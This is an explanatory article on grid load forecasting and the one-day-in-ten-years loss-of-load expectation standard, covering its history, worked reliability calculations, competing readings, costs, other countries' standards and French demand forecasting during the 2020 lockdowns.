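# Electricity load forecasting and reliability standards as probabilistic guarantees

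## What a grid reliability target promises

Electricity load forecasting estimates how much power a grid's customers will draw at some future moment, which may be an hour or ten years away. "Load" is the industry's word for demand. Grid operators, the organizations that balance supply and demand over a region, use short-range forecasts to decide which power plants should run tomorrow and long-range ones to judge whether the region will have enough plants. Covering every combination of heat, cold and mechanical failure would cost more than anyone wants to pay, so planners choose a frequency of shortage that they will tolerate. In much of North America, they have chosen one day in ten years. That figure doesn't count most of the power cuts that customers experience, and it comes from a computer model.

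### Supply and load at every instant

Grids store very little electricity. Batteries are beginning to change this, but power plants still have to generate most electricity at the instant customers use it. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes each of North America's four large grids, or interconnections, as essentially one large machine. The conventional generators in an interconnection spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles per second in the United States. When load exceeds generation, the extra energy comes from the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls. The sudden loss of one large generator in Kentucky can lower the frequency from Miami to Toronto. The momentum of the turbines slows the fall, and automatic governors on the other generators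 feed in more steam before a human operator could act.

Sometimes that is not enough. Large swings in frequency cause vibrations that can damage turbines, and a grid that keeps slowing will collapse. Automatic switches therefore disconnect groups of customers once the frequency drops far enough. This deliberate disconnection, called load shedding, keeps demand from exceeding supply and bringing down the whole grid.

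Operators can also shed load by hand, and a shortage of power plants usually gives them time to do so. *Metrics Explainers*, a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), describes a typical case in which the shortage builds over many minutes or hours, and operators see it coming in the forecast and ask customers to conserve. They may then run down their reserves and lower the voltage before they cut anyone off. Operators usually rotate the cuts, disconnecting one set of local lines for 20 to 30 minutes before reconnecting it and moving on to the next, according to the *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026), a yearly study by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Some shortages end without any cuts because a neighboring grid sends emergency power. A planning model may still record a "loss of load" on such a day, though no customer noticed anything.

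### Operators and regulators

PJM, one of the largest grid operators, covers thirteen mostly eastern states and Washington, D.C. ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, runs the grid in most of Texas as a separate interconnection, with only small ties to the others. Neither owns the power plants it dispatches.

NERC and FERC, a federal agency, oversee the operators in the United States, and both owe their present role to blackouts. After a failure in Ontario in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people, the industry created NERC to write voluntary rules, according to FERC's *Reliability Explainer*. A still larger blackout in August 2003 led Congress to make the rules binding in 2005. Today NERC's drafting teams write the standards, industry groups vote on them, and FERC approves or rejects them. A violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day.

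These binding rules do not cover how many power plants a region needs. The U.S. Code gives neither body the power to order new plants or to enforce standards for adequacy, and it preserves the states' authority over both. No federal body therefore enforces the one-day-in-ten-years target. NERC can study adequacy and issue warnings. In January 2026 it found that 13 of the 23 areas it assesses face adequacy problems within ten years. Its outlook for the coming winter adds that limits on pipelines and transmission lines could leave parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England short of power in extreme weather (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). New York's grid operator projects a deficit of about 225 megawatts (MW) from 2033, growing to 1,850 MW by 2036 (Walton, 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning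 2033*).

### Adequacy and security

Engineers divide reliability into two parts. Resource adequacy means having enough generation and flexible demand to meet load, after allowing for plants that are out of service. Operational security, which NERC now calls operating reliability, is the grid's ability to withstand a sudden disturbance such as a short circuit or the loss of a major line.

Security has its own rules. The main one, the N-1 criterion, requires operators to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of its most important generator or line at any moment. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to make the grid able to survive the next one. Operators can apply this rule without estimating how often generators fail, because they must always be prepared for a failure.

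Security also requires operators to keep voltage within a range across the network, since low voltage can make the grid collapse and high voltage can send electric arcs across equipment. Spain and Portugal lost all their power in a voltage failure on 28 April 2025. The expert panel's final report from ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, generator disconnections and several other factors. It was the first blackout of its kind caused by excessive voltage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the cascade took about 90 seconds and cut off 25,638 MW of load in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

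An adequacy study could not have predicted this, because such studies compare available generating capacity with demand and generally leave out voltage. A country could have far more power plants than it needs and still black out in a minute and a half.

The one-day-in-ten-years target also leaves out the local network. By NERC's count, the lower-voltage lines that deliver power to streets and buildings account for 80% of all interruptions, so a household that loses power one evening has probably lost it to a fault nearby.

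### Why a million households are easier to forecast than one

An adequacy study starts from load, which is far more predictable for a region than for a house. *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting* (Sevlian and Rajagopal, 2014) cites typical forecast errors of up to 30% for individual homes, compared with 1% to 2% for large substations and whole power systems. Planners can't predict when one family will switch on its oven, but across a million families the early and late uses nearly cancel out, provided that the families decide independently.

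That proviso matters a great deal, as a worked example shows. Take a million households that draw 1 kilowatt (kW) each on average, so that the total averages a million kW, or 1,000 MW. Let the standard deviation of each household, its typical distance from the average, also be 1 kW. The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then

$$\text{Var}(\text{total}) = N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2$$

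where $N$ is the number of households, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one household and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them: 0 if they vary independently, 1 if they move in lockstep.

With $\rho = 0$, the second term vanishes, so the variance is one million, the standard deviation is 1,000 kW, and the total varies by 0.1%. If $\rho$ is instead 0.01, a correlation so weak that someone comparing two households' meters would hardly notice it, the second term multiplies it by almost a trillion. This raises the variance to about 10 billion and the standard deviation to about 100,000 kW, so the total varies by about 10%, a hundred times as much as before. Adding customers barely reduces this percentage. With ten million households, the total would vary by 0.03% if $\rho$ were 0, but still by about 10% if $\rho$ were 0.01.

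Real households' electricity use rises and falls together because they share weather and routines. They run their air conditioners in the same heat wave and cook dinner at about the same hour. Much of this shared variation can be predicted from the temperature, the time of day and the date, so a forecaster can subtract it. Only the correlation that remains adds to the forecast error. If the forecast reduces the correlation from 0.01 to 0.0001, the error in the example falls from 10% to about 1%, close to what forecasters of large systems achieve.

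Sevlian and Rajagopal looked for this pattern in a year of hourly meter readings from more than 180,000 customers of Pacific Gas & Electric, a Californian utility. They drew random groups of homes, from a single one up to about 100,000, and forecast each group's load an hour ahead. The percentage error fell steeply as the groups grew, then levelled off at a floor. With their simplest method, the floor was about 2%, reached at a load of around 2.2 MW, or some two thousand homes. A refined version of the method lowered the floor to 1.2%. When they used that version to forecast four hours ahead, the floor rose to about 11%, though forecasters who tune a method to one system do much better. They attribute the floor to leftover correlation between households, errors in forecasting the average household's daily pattern, or both.

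Having many customers averages out only the independent part of the forecast error. For the rest, a forecaster relies on weather and people's routines continuing to affect demand as they did in the past data.

### How planners measure a shortage

The simplest measure of adequacy is the reserve margin, which is expected available capacity minus expected peak load, as a percentage of peak load. A region that expects a peak of 100,000 MW and has 115,000 MW available has a margin of 15%. The margin does not measure how likely a shortage is, so planners usually work out the margin they need from the loss-of-load expectation (LOLE), the average number of days per year on which a model predicts that supply will fall short of demand. The one-day-in-ten-years standard is an LOLE no higher than 0.1 days per year, and NERC lists some version of it for 14 of its 23 areas.

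Any day with a shortage counts as one day, however brief the shortage. *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric* (Tindemans, Stephen and Figueroa Acevedo, 2021) illustrates this with a weather bureau in a dry country that tallies rainy days, where a day with one hour of rain counts the same as a day with twelve. One day in ten years therefore does not mean 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. Planners have often made that conversion, which permits a less reliable grid.

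Duration has a separate measure, loss-of-load hours, which is the average number of hours per year in which the model predicts a shortfall. Expected unserved energy is the average amount of energy per year that customers want but the model predicts they will not get. It is the only one of these measures that reflects the depth of a shortage. If two shortages last three hours each and one is three times as deep, they count equally toward loss-of-load hours, but the deeper one leaves three times as much energy unserved. Australia plans to a limit on expected unserved energy of 0.002% of annual demand.

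LOLE, loss-of-load hours and unserved energy are all averages over many simulated years, and few actual years are close to the average. *Beyond Expected Values Evolving Metrics for Resource Adequacy Assessment* (Stenclik, Stephen and colleagues) gives the example of a grid whose expected shortfall is three hours a year. The most likely result in any given year is no shortfall, with perhaps thirty consecutive hours once in a decade. People often misread the figure as three hours every year.

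### A probability inside a model

FERC's staff concede that neither the agency nor anyone else can guarantee that blackouts will not occur. Planners use models that simulate hundreds or thousands of years, varying weather, load and breakdowns at random, and count the days on which supply falls short. The count is correct for the simulated years, but planners can claim only that shortages on the real grid will average no more than one day in ten years if load, weather and power plants behave as the model assumes.

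That "if" covers several assumptions. For the baseline of its January 2026 assessment, NERC assumed that equipment would be available as often as in the past, that new plants would open on schedule, and that peak load would reflect average peak weather, with an even chance that actual demand would be higher. NERC says its projections are not predictions. Models may also assume that power plants break down independently of one another, and the arithmetic of the million households applies here too. If one cold spell can stop many plants at once, a model that treats their failures as independent will greatly underestimate the chance of a deep shortage.

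Such a mistake can go unnoticed for years. If shortage days came independently and at exactly the target rate, a grid would have a 37% chance of having none in ten years. A grid with twice that rate would still have a 14% chance. A decade without shortages is therefore weak evidence that the model was right, so planners have to rely largely on checking its inputs, such as the outage records, the weather data and the load forecast. Some AI researchers now propose similarly conditional guarantees for AI systems that would control power grids. The designers of those guarantees may be able to learn from times when grid planners' own assumptions failed or came under strain.

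## The one-day-in-ten-years standard

Engineers settled on the one-day-in-ten-years standard between 1947 and the early 1960s. People who later searched the early papers found no calculation that justifies ten years over five or twenty. The method for checking whether a grid meets the standard is much better documented, and for a very small grid it can be done on a pocket calculator.

### Where the number came from

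By about 1933, engineers had begun using probability to work out how many power plants a grid needs. They published little until 1947, when the American Institute of Electrical Engineers devoted a conference session to the subject in Chicago. Roy Billinton of the University of Saskatchewan compiled a bibliography of the subject in 1966. Half a century later, he and Kelvin Chu of General Electric searched its papers for any that proposed a target and gave a reason for it. *Early Evolution of LOLP* (Billinton and Chu, 2015) traces the history, and their slides, *Early History on the Application of Probability Methods*, go through the papers one at a time. LOLP, or loss-of-load probability, was the engineers' usual name for what North American planners now call LOLE.

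The Chicago papers did not agree on a target. G. Calabrese, an engineer at Consolidated Edison in New York, illustrated the method with several probabilities and recommended none of them. H. P. Seelye thought a shortage once in 20, 30 or 50 years might be reasonable. E. S. Loane and C. W. Watchorn put the acceptable range between one day in 27 years and one day in 88, and implied that one day in 8.66 years might be undesirable. They all thought the choice should depend on judgment and local conditions.

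By 1950 Watchorn recommended one day in 8 to 10 years, and his worked example used 8.66 years, the figure he had doubted three years before. Commenting on another engineer's paper, he called one day in ten years "both reasonable and adequate" and cited three of his own papers in support. Billinton and Chu checked all three and found that he had recommended or mentioned the figure in each without explaining how or why he chose it.

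Other engineers in the 1950s used one day in 7 years or one in 14.6, and one pair proposed a limit of once in 5 years, which they said rested essentially on judgment. After 1958 nearly every paper used one day in ten years. In 1960 a working group compared three ways of measuring reliability but named no target, and wrote that choosing one would require "informed judgement". In a comment on its report, Watchorn described 0.1 days a year as generally accepted, though he allowed that the savings might justify a break with tradition. By 1964 he was quoting the figure without qualification.

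Some writers credit Calabrese instead. *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition* (Stenclik, 2024) quotes the target Calabrese suggested in 1950, one day in about 50 years. That figure counted only shortages that remained after operators had lowered the voltage to reduce demand. Without the voltage reduction, Calabrese explained, the same grid would fall short about one day in 5.6 years, so his definition of a shortage changed the figure about ninefold.

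Watchorn had added the condition that planners should include the likely error in their load forecasts. Omitting that error lowers the calculated LOLE of any grid, which lets a planner meet the target with fewer plants. Billinton and Chu close their history with the same warning, that a target such as 0.1 means little without a list of the risks included in the calculation.

PJM's members approved the standard in the early 1970s. Rocha Garrido (2022), in *Education*, a set of slides for PJM's stakeholders, reports that PJM knows of no study that justifies it by weighing the cost of plants against the benefit of avoiding shortages. Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger (2011), in *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning*, found only one justification in the literature, which was that the standard roughly matches the reliability customers were used to. Tindemans and colleagues, writing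 for a working group of the engineers' professional body, call it arbitrary. PJM still uses it, and a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator measured the region against it in September 2026, according to DiGangi (2026), in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*.

### How planners calculate LOLE

The calculation starts from each power plant's chance of being out of service. Engineers use outage records to estimate the probability of a forced outage, which is an unplanned loss of all or part of a plant's output. A committee under Calabrese published the first of several compilations of such records in 1949.

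A small example grid has five 100 MW generating units, each out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. Its daily peak load is 400 MW on 10 days of the year and 300 MW on the other 355.

The next step is to find the probability of each level of available capacity. For $n$ identical units with an outage rate of $q$, the chance that exactly $k$ are out is

$$P(k \text{ out}) = \binom{n}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

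With five units, there is a 77.4% chance that none is out, a 20.4% chance that one is, a 2.1% chance that two are, and about a 0.1% chance that three or more are. Real power plants differ in size and reliability, so planners build the distribution by adding one unit at a time. If the new unit has capacity $C$ and outage rate $q$, then the probability that $x$ MW are out becomes

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) = (1-q)\,P_{\text{old}}(x) + q\,P_{\text{old}}(x-C)$$

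The first term covers the case in which the new unit works and the older units account for all $x$ MW. The second covers the case in which the new unit is out, so the older units account for only $x-C$ MW.

Planners then compare this distribution with each day's peak. On a 400 MW day, the five-unit grid falls short if two or more units are out, which has a probability of 2.26%. On a 300 MW day, it falls short if three or more are out, which has a probability of 0.116%. Adding these probabilities over all 365 days gives an LOLE of 0.64 days a year, more than six times the limit. The planners therefore add a sixth unit and repeat the calculation.

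| | Five units | Six units |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shortage on a 400 MW day | 2.26% | 0.223% |
| Chance of a shortage on a 300 MW day | 0.116% | 0.0086% |
| Expected shortage days, from 10 days at 400 MW | 0.226 | 0.022 |
| Expected shortage days, from 355 days at 300 MW | 0.411 | 0.031 |
| LOLE, in days a year | 0.637 | 0.053 |

With six units the LOLE is 0.053, so the grid meets the standard. More than half of that LOLE comes from the 355 days of moderate load, even though a shortfall on any one of them is very unlikely.

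The reserve margin of this grid is 50%, because 600 MW of plant serves a peak of 400 MW. A large grid can usually meet the same target with a margin of about 15%. Losing one unit there removes a much smaller share of the total, and independent breakdowns average out across many units much as independent households do. Large grids can also import power from their neighbors. Planners' simulations of large grids estimate the same sum of daily probabilities. A regional NERC standard for part of the eastern United States requires planners to calculate the reserve margin at which that sum equals 0.1. Stenclik points out that the standard does not require anyone to build that much plant.

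The LOLE is very sensitive to the outage rate. If each of the six units were out 6% of the time instead of 5%, the LOLE would rise from 0.053 to 0.1002, and the grid would narrowly miss the one-day-in-ten-years standard. Outage rates do change. NERC reported that the energy unavailable from coal plants rose by 39.8 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the energy unavailable from gas plants rose by 19.1 (DiGangi, 2026, *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*).

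### Adding one storm a decade

So far the units have failed independently. Now suppose that one of the 400 MW days in each decade brings a severe storm that gives every unit a 40% chance of being out, perhaps because equipment freezes or gas runs short.

On the storm day, the chance that three or more of the six units are out is 46%. The storm comes once in ten years, so it adds about a tenth of that, or 0.045 days, to the yearly LOLE. This brings the total to 0.098, so the grid still meets the one-day-in-ten-years standard, even though the next big storm has a nearly even chance of causing a shortage.

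A slightly higher outage rate all year round gives an LOLE of 0.1002 days per year, which fails the 0.1 standard, even though the chance of a shortage on any 400 MW day stays below 0.4%. A storm that raises the chance to 46% on one day gives an LOLE of 0.098, which passes. The two results are nearly equal because LOLE adds up the daily probabilities, regardless of whether the risk is spread across the year or concentrated in a few days. A storm that came once in thirty years and made a shortage certain would add only 0.033.

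This assumes that the planners know about the storm. If they know only the average outage rate over the decade, the storm will be hard to detect, because one bad day in 3,650 raises the average from 5% to 5.01%. A model that applies this average to every day and treats the units as independent gives an LOLE of about 0.053, as if there were no storm. Adding more plants of the same kind would not help much either. A seventh unit would lower the chance of a shortage on the storm day only to 29%, since the storm could stop it too.

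Carden and colleagues described a real example of this problem in April 2011. They wrote that recent weather in Texas and the Southwest had shown that cold can stop several generators at once by affecting both power plants and gas supplies, and that many adequacy studies did not account for weather well enough.

### One day, one event or 24 hours

Planners have read "one day in ten years" in three ways. Some allow one day with any shortage in ten years. Others allow one event in ten years, where an event is an unbroken run of shortage hours. The most lenient reading allows 24 hours of shortage in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year.

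The confusion arose because engineers in the 1940s looked only at each day's peak, so they had no need to distinguish a day with a shortage from a day-long shortage. Tindemans and colleagues note that Calabrese himself described his measure both as a number of days and as a fraction of time. Once computers could simulate every hour, planners had to convert the old target into hours, and many multiplied by 24.

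If a typical shortage lasts three hours, a limit of 24 hours in ten years allows shortages on eight days instead of one. Rocha Garrido calculates that in PJM an LOLE of 0.1 days a year corresponded to about 0.36 hours of shortage a year in 2022, so a limit of 2.4 hours a year would permit nearly seven times as many hours. He expected the gap to widen as wind, solar and batteries spread, because he thought the hours of shortage for a given LOLE would probably fall.

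The difference is expensive. For a 40,000 MW grid with strong links to its neighbors, Carden and colleagues found that a standard of one event in ten years requires a reserve margin of 14.5%, while a standard of 2.4 hours a year requires only 10%. Meeting the stricter standard therefore takes roughly 1,800 MW more power plant capacity.

The event and day readings are closer to each other, and either can be stricter. EPRI ranks one event in ten years as the most demanding of the three readings. That holds when shortages tend to come twice in a day, for example at the morning and evening peaks, because two events then fall on one day. The order can reverse in a long storm, because EPRI's definitions imply that an unbroken shortage from Monday to Wednesday is one event but three days.

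Two planners who both count days can still get different answers. If one checks only the peak hour and the other checks all 24, the second will find more shortage days. They may also define a shortage differently, since some models count one as soon as operators can no longer keep their full reserves, and others only when customers lose power. *Energy and Capacity Markets* (Pfeifenberger, Newell and Spees, 2014) summarizes a study for FERC which found that such choices can move the required reserve margin by up to five percentage points, even among planners who all use 0.1. Published lists sometimes differ on which reading a planner uses. Rocha Garrido's slides give the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, a limit of 2.4 hours a year, while EPRI's *Regional Standards*, compiled from information of about the same date, gives it 0.1 days.

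### Standards in other countries

Few countries outside North America define their reliability standard by days of shortage. Most of the European standards that EPRI lists limit hours of shortage, and some other countries limit unserved energy or simply require a reserve margin. The table shows a selection of standards as they stood in 2021 and 2022.

| Place | Planning standard |
|---|---|
| PJM and most of North America | 0.1 days of shortage a year |
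| Malaysia | 1 day a year |
| Great Britain, France, Poland, Singapore | 3 hours a year |
| Ireland | 8 hours a year |
| Oman | 24 hours a year |
| Belgium | 3 hours a year on average, and 20 hours in a 1-in-20 bad year |
| Australia's National Electricity Market | 0.002% of annual energy unserved |
| India | 0.05% of annual energy unserved, with a limit on the probability of shortage |
| Japan | reserve margin of at least 8% in each region |

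Great Britain allows three hours of shortage a year, more than eight times PJM's 0.36, so its standard looks much looser. The comparison is inexact because a "shortage" may include hours in which operators call on emergency supplies and nobody loses power. If cuts fell evenly on all customers, Australia's limit of 0.002% of energy unserved would mean about 10 minutes without power per customer a year, and India's limit of 0.05% would mean more than four hours.

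The days, hours and energy of shortage can all be calculated from the same outage distribution. A teaching example in NERC's *Probabilistic Fundamentals Workshop Course Materials* (2017) uses a tiny, deliberately unreliable 105 MW grid over 100 days. When 50 MW are out, which has a probability of 0.44%, load exceeds the remaining capacity for 1,600 of the 2,400 hours, and 16,000 MWh would go unserved. Multiplying the hours of shortage at each outage level by that level's probability and adding the results gives 18.8 hours. The same calculation for energy gives 232 MWh.

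However, there is no fixed way to convert between the results, because the conversion depends on how long and how deep a particular grid's shortages are. Pfeifenberger and colleagues report that the FERC study's hypothetical 50,000 MW grid requires a reserve margin of 15.2% to meet the standard of 0.1 events a year, but only 9.6% to keep unserved energy below 0.001% of demand, a limit twice as strict as Australia's.

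European countries also choose the number differently from North American planners, who mostly inherited theirs. EU rules set out a common method for deriving it from the cost of new plants and the value customers place on supply. Each country applies the method to its own figures, so the result can change as those figures change.

### How long a test would take

Counting shortage days is a slow way to check whether a grid meets the standard. If shortage days occur independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $n$ years is $e^{-\lambda n}$. At the target rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of ten years with no shortage days is 37%.

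A regulator would need about 30 years without a shortage day to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that a grid's true rate is below 0.1 shortage days per year. A grid with a rate of exactly 0.1 would have an $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, chance of such a record. Even a grid with half that rate would have only a 22% chance.

Proving that a grid is worse than its target is hardly easier. The standard allows an average of one shortage day in ten years, but a grid that exactly meets it would still have three or more in about 8% of decades by chance. The regulator would therefore have to see at least four before rejecting the 0.1 rate at the same significance level. A grid with three times the permitted rate would reach four in only about 35% of decades, so its failure to meet the standard would usually go undetected.

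These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that shortage days are independent. A single storm can cause several in a row, and four consecutive shortage days are much weaker evidence about the long-run rate than four separate ones. The grid also changes during the wait. After 30 years, many of the plants running at the start of the record will have closed, and customers will be using electricity for different things. Pooling records from several regions would provide data faster, but neighboring regions share weather and import power from each other, so their records are not independent.

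Planners can reach much greater precision inside a model. In one simulation that Tindemans and colleagues report, the estimated LOLE was 0.1004 days a year, give or take 4.3%, after about 5,000 simulated years. That margin covers only random sampling error, not errors in the model's inputs.

### What the standard costs

Economists have objected to the standard since at least the 1970s. Each additional power plant costs money every year, whether or not anyone needs it, and at some point that cost exceeds the losses from the shortages it prevents. Economists measure those losses using the value of lost load, the average loss to customers for each megawatt-hour they want but do not get.

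In the simplest version of the argument, one extra megawatt of plant runs only during shortages. If there are $H$ hours of shortage a year, the extra megawatt saves customers $V \times H$, where $V$ is the value of lost load. It is worth building as long as this exceeds its yearly cost, $K$, so the best number of shortage hours is

$$H = \frac{K}{V}$$

The FERC study assumed that a new plant costs $120,000 per MW a year and that the value of lost load is $7,500 per MWh, which would make 16 hours of shortage a year economically optimal. At the same plant cost, PJM's 0.36 hours would be optimal only if customers valued lost load at about $335,000 per MWh, some 45 times as much.

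The formula understates the value of an additional plant, which is also useful when there is no shortage, for example by replacing emergency purchases at very high prices. The study's simulations included such savings, and the lowest-cost reserve margin was still well below the 15.2% required for 0.1 events a year. Pfeifenberger and colleagues put the lowest-cost margin at 10.3% for a regulated utility's customers and 7.9% for society as a whole. Doubling the value of lost load raised the 10.3% only to 11.6%.

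Telson (1975) had come to a similar view much earlier in *The Economies of Alternative Levels of Reliability for Electric Power Generation Systems*, and suggested relaxing the target to at least five days in ten years. Carden and colleagues compare the gain with the power cuts that customers already experience. If operators cut off 5% of load at a time, the average customer loses about 7 minutes of power a year under a limit of 2.4 hours a year, and about 1 minute under a limit of one event in ten years. Failures in local networks account for about 150 minutes a year, so a household would hardly notice which reading its grid operator had chosen.

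But Carden and colleagues also argue that most of the economic harm from a shortage of plants comes through prices, as Californians found in the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, and that a larger reserve insures against very expensive years. Relying on the standard alone can therefore lead to a reserve that is too small or too large, depending on the grid. When the FERC study removed the hypothetical grid's links to its neighbors, the margin needed for 0.1 events a year rose to 18.5% and the cheapest margin rose to 16.5%, so the standard was almost economic.

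Less money is also at stake than the gap in reserve margins suggests. *The economics of reliability for electric generation systems*, a report from MIT's Energy Laboratory in the 1970s, concluded that reliability levels were probably too high but that lowering them could save only a few percent of total system costs. A later study of Texas put the extra cost of meeting the standard at about 1% of what customers pay. When the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro examined reserve margins from 18% to 38%, it found that total cost, including customers' losses from outages, changed little over a wide range. According to Billinton and Chu, its planners chose the more reliable end of that range because costs rise faster with too little generating capacity than with too much, and because their model left out some risks.

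This is a reasonable defense of erring on the high side, though it doesn't justify 0.1 in particular. It also shows how much the economic method depends on judgment. Researchers at Saskatchewan sent Canadian customers about 50,000 questionnaires over 12 years to find out what outages cost them, and Billinton and Chu still describe such estimates as imprecise.

### Frequency without size

LOLE ignores the size and length of a shortage, whatever the limit. Stenclik, writing for a task force of the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers, considers this a critical omission because doubling the size or length of an outage more than doubles the damage. Food keeps for a few hours in a refrigerator without power, and a house stays warm for a while, but after two days without power in a winter storm, people may be in danger.

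The six-unit grid shows how much the measure can miss. Suppose that shortages last three hours on ordinary days and 24 hours on the storm day. Adding the storm nearly doubles the LOLE but multiplies the expected unserved energy by about eleven, because storm shortages are longer and usually deeper. On the storm day, the grid has an 18% chance of being able to serve no more than half of its load.

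Batteries add a further difficulty because the number of hours of cuts depends on how operators discharge them. In an example from Stenclik, a grid's batteries can cover 6 MWh of a 20 MWh shortfall, leaving 14 MWh unserved whatever the operators do. If they discharge the batteries as soon as the shortage starts, customers face five hours of cuts. If they save the energy for the hours in which it can cover the whole gap, customers face four. If they spread it thinly, the cuts last eight hours but never exceed 2 MW, half the maximum depth of the other two cases. A standard that counts hours would favor the four-hour schedule, though many customers might prefer the shallow cuts.

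Stenclik recommends that planners keep LOLE and add expected unserved energy and some measure of the worst cases. EPRI warns that unserved energy gives little weight to frequent small shortages, which do limited harm but which customers and politicians may not tolerate. Like LOLE, expected unserved energy is an average, so it can obscure a rare disaster. Belgium's additional limit for a 1-in-20 bad year is one way to address that problem. Several North American regions have begun to write standards with more than one part.

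### The case for a familiar rule

The one-day-in-ten-years standard has survived partly because it is familiar. EPRI notes that planners have little experience setting a limit on unserved energy, and that some find such a limit harder to explain. A regulator who has to approve the cost of new plants can explain "one day in ten years" to the public in a sentence, even if the public understands it slightly differently.

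The Pacific Northwest's experience favors a simple standard. In 2008, its regional planning body adopted a standard that translated a simulated probability of shortage into separate reserve margins for winter and summer and a yearly energy balance. After each assessment, planners spent much of their time explaining why these figures differed from similar ones in utilities' own reports. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *A New Resource Adequacy Standard for the Pacific Northwest* (2011) describes the replacement, a single rule that no more than 5% of simulated years may contain a significant shortage. The council compares the rule to a smoke alarm and says it would have given a warning in about 1995. An accompanying yearly report gives the size, length and timing of the simulated shortages.

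The smoke alarm comparison suits the Northwest, where the standard doesn't require anyone to build anything and a failed test only leads the region's utilities to discuss what to do. In much of North America, however, planners use LOLE to set the reserve margin, which determines how much capacity customers pay for. A planner choosing between another gas plant, a larger battery and insulation for existing plants needs to know what kind of shortage to expect. The six-unit grid would have an LOLE of about 0.1 whether its shortages came from slightly unreliable machinery or one severe storm, but the two problems would need different remedies.

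## The French demand forecast and the 2020 lockdowns

The planners of the six-unit grid knew in advance that load would peak at 400 MW on ten days of the year, but real planners have to forecast load. French forecasters usually predict the next day's national load to within 1% or 2%, using the temperature, the calendar and recent load. When France locked down in March 2020, a standard model's error rose to about 5% for several weeks because the model kept forecasting the load of an ordinary working week.

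### A sum of fitted curves

Électricité de France (EDF), the country's main electricity supplier, relies chiefly on generalized additive models, or GAMs. A GAM adds up the separate effects of several inputs and estimates the shape of each effect from past data:

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x_{t,j}) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the load at time $t$, $\beta_0$ is a constant, each $x_{t,j}$ is an input such as the temperature, each $f_j$ is a fitted curve, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the random error. A straight line would not fit the effect of temperature, because French load rises both as the weather gets colder, since many homes have electric heating, and in hot weather, when people turn on air conditioners. The fitting procedure penalizes sharp bends, so the curves follow the general pattern in the data and ignore most of the noise.

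*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes a version with 48 models, one for each half-hour of the day, that all use the same inputs.

| Input | What the term captures |
|---|---|
| Day of the week, with separate values for summer and winter time | The working week and the weekend |
| Load at the same time the day before, weighted differently for each day of the week | Recent conditions, allowing for the usual rise from Sunday to Monday |
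| Load at the same time a week before | Recent conditions on the same weekday |
| The date, as a running count | Slow growth or decline over the years |
| Time of year | The seasons, including holiday months |
| Temperature, with a curve that can change over the years | Heating and cooling |
| Averages of past temperatures that give older readings less weight | Buildings that warm up and cool down slowly |
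| Similar averages of the daily minimum and maximum | Recent cold nights and warm days |

None of these inputs measures whether people have gone to work. The model uses the calendar as a proxy, which is reliable as long as offices, schools and factories are open on an ordinary weekday, such as a Tuesday in March.

### Forecast errors for a day, a year and a decade

Forecasters usually report two measures of error. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average size of the error as a share of the load, and the root mean square error (RMSE) is in megawatts and gives extra weight to large errors:

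$$\text{MAPE} = 100 \times \text{mean}\!\left(\frac{|e_t|}{y_t}\right) \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{mean}\!\left(e_t^2\right)}$$

where $e_t$ is the forecast minus the actual load, and each mean runs over all the half-hours in the test. If the load is 50,000 MW in two half-hours and the forecasts miss by 500 MW and 1,500 MW, the MAPE is 2% and the RMSE is about 1,118 MW. Neither measure distinguishes a forecast that is too high from one that is too low.

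Between September 2019 and mid-March 2020, the GAM that Obst and colleagues tested had a MAPE of 1.39% and an RMSE of 1,085 MW. They gave it observed temperatures, so these figures exclude weather forecast errors.

Forecasts for the next day can use a good weather forecast and very recent load, which aren't available for forecasts a year ahead. Zimmermann and Ziel (2024), in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, used GAMs to forecast every hour of the coming year in 24 European countries, with typical seasonal temperatures in place of a weather forecast. Their full model missed French load by 3.8 gigawatts (GW) on average, about four times the 0.95 GW error of the day-ahead forecasts from the French grid operator, RTE. Leaving out the typical temperatures raised the average error by 18% in France, compared with 5% in Germany, where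 load depends much less on the weather.

The main uncertainty in a ten-year forecast is the general level of demand, which depends on the economy, population, fuel prices and the equipment people buy. Planners can use many past years of weather data, but they have to assume a rate of growth. They also have little chance to check their accuracy, because a ten-year forecast takes ten years to test once, while a day-ahead model can be tested hundreds of times in a year or two.

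Machine learning has improved short-range forecasts, though by less than its progress in other fields might suggest. In *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting*, Drobac, Brégère and colleagues (2026) forecast French load two days ahead from January 2024 to June 2026. A fixed GAM had a MAPE of 2.16%, a GAM that updated itself had 1.85%, and a neural network called TiDE had 1.72%. Their own method, a linear model that summarizes recent paths of load and temperature and updates itself daily, had 1.66%, which was not significantly better than TiDE.

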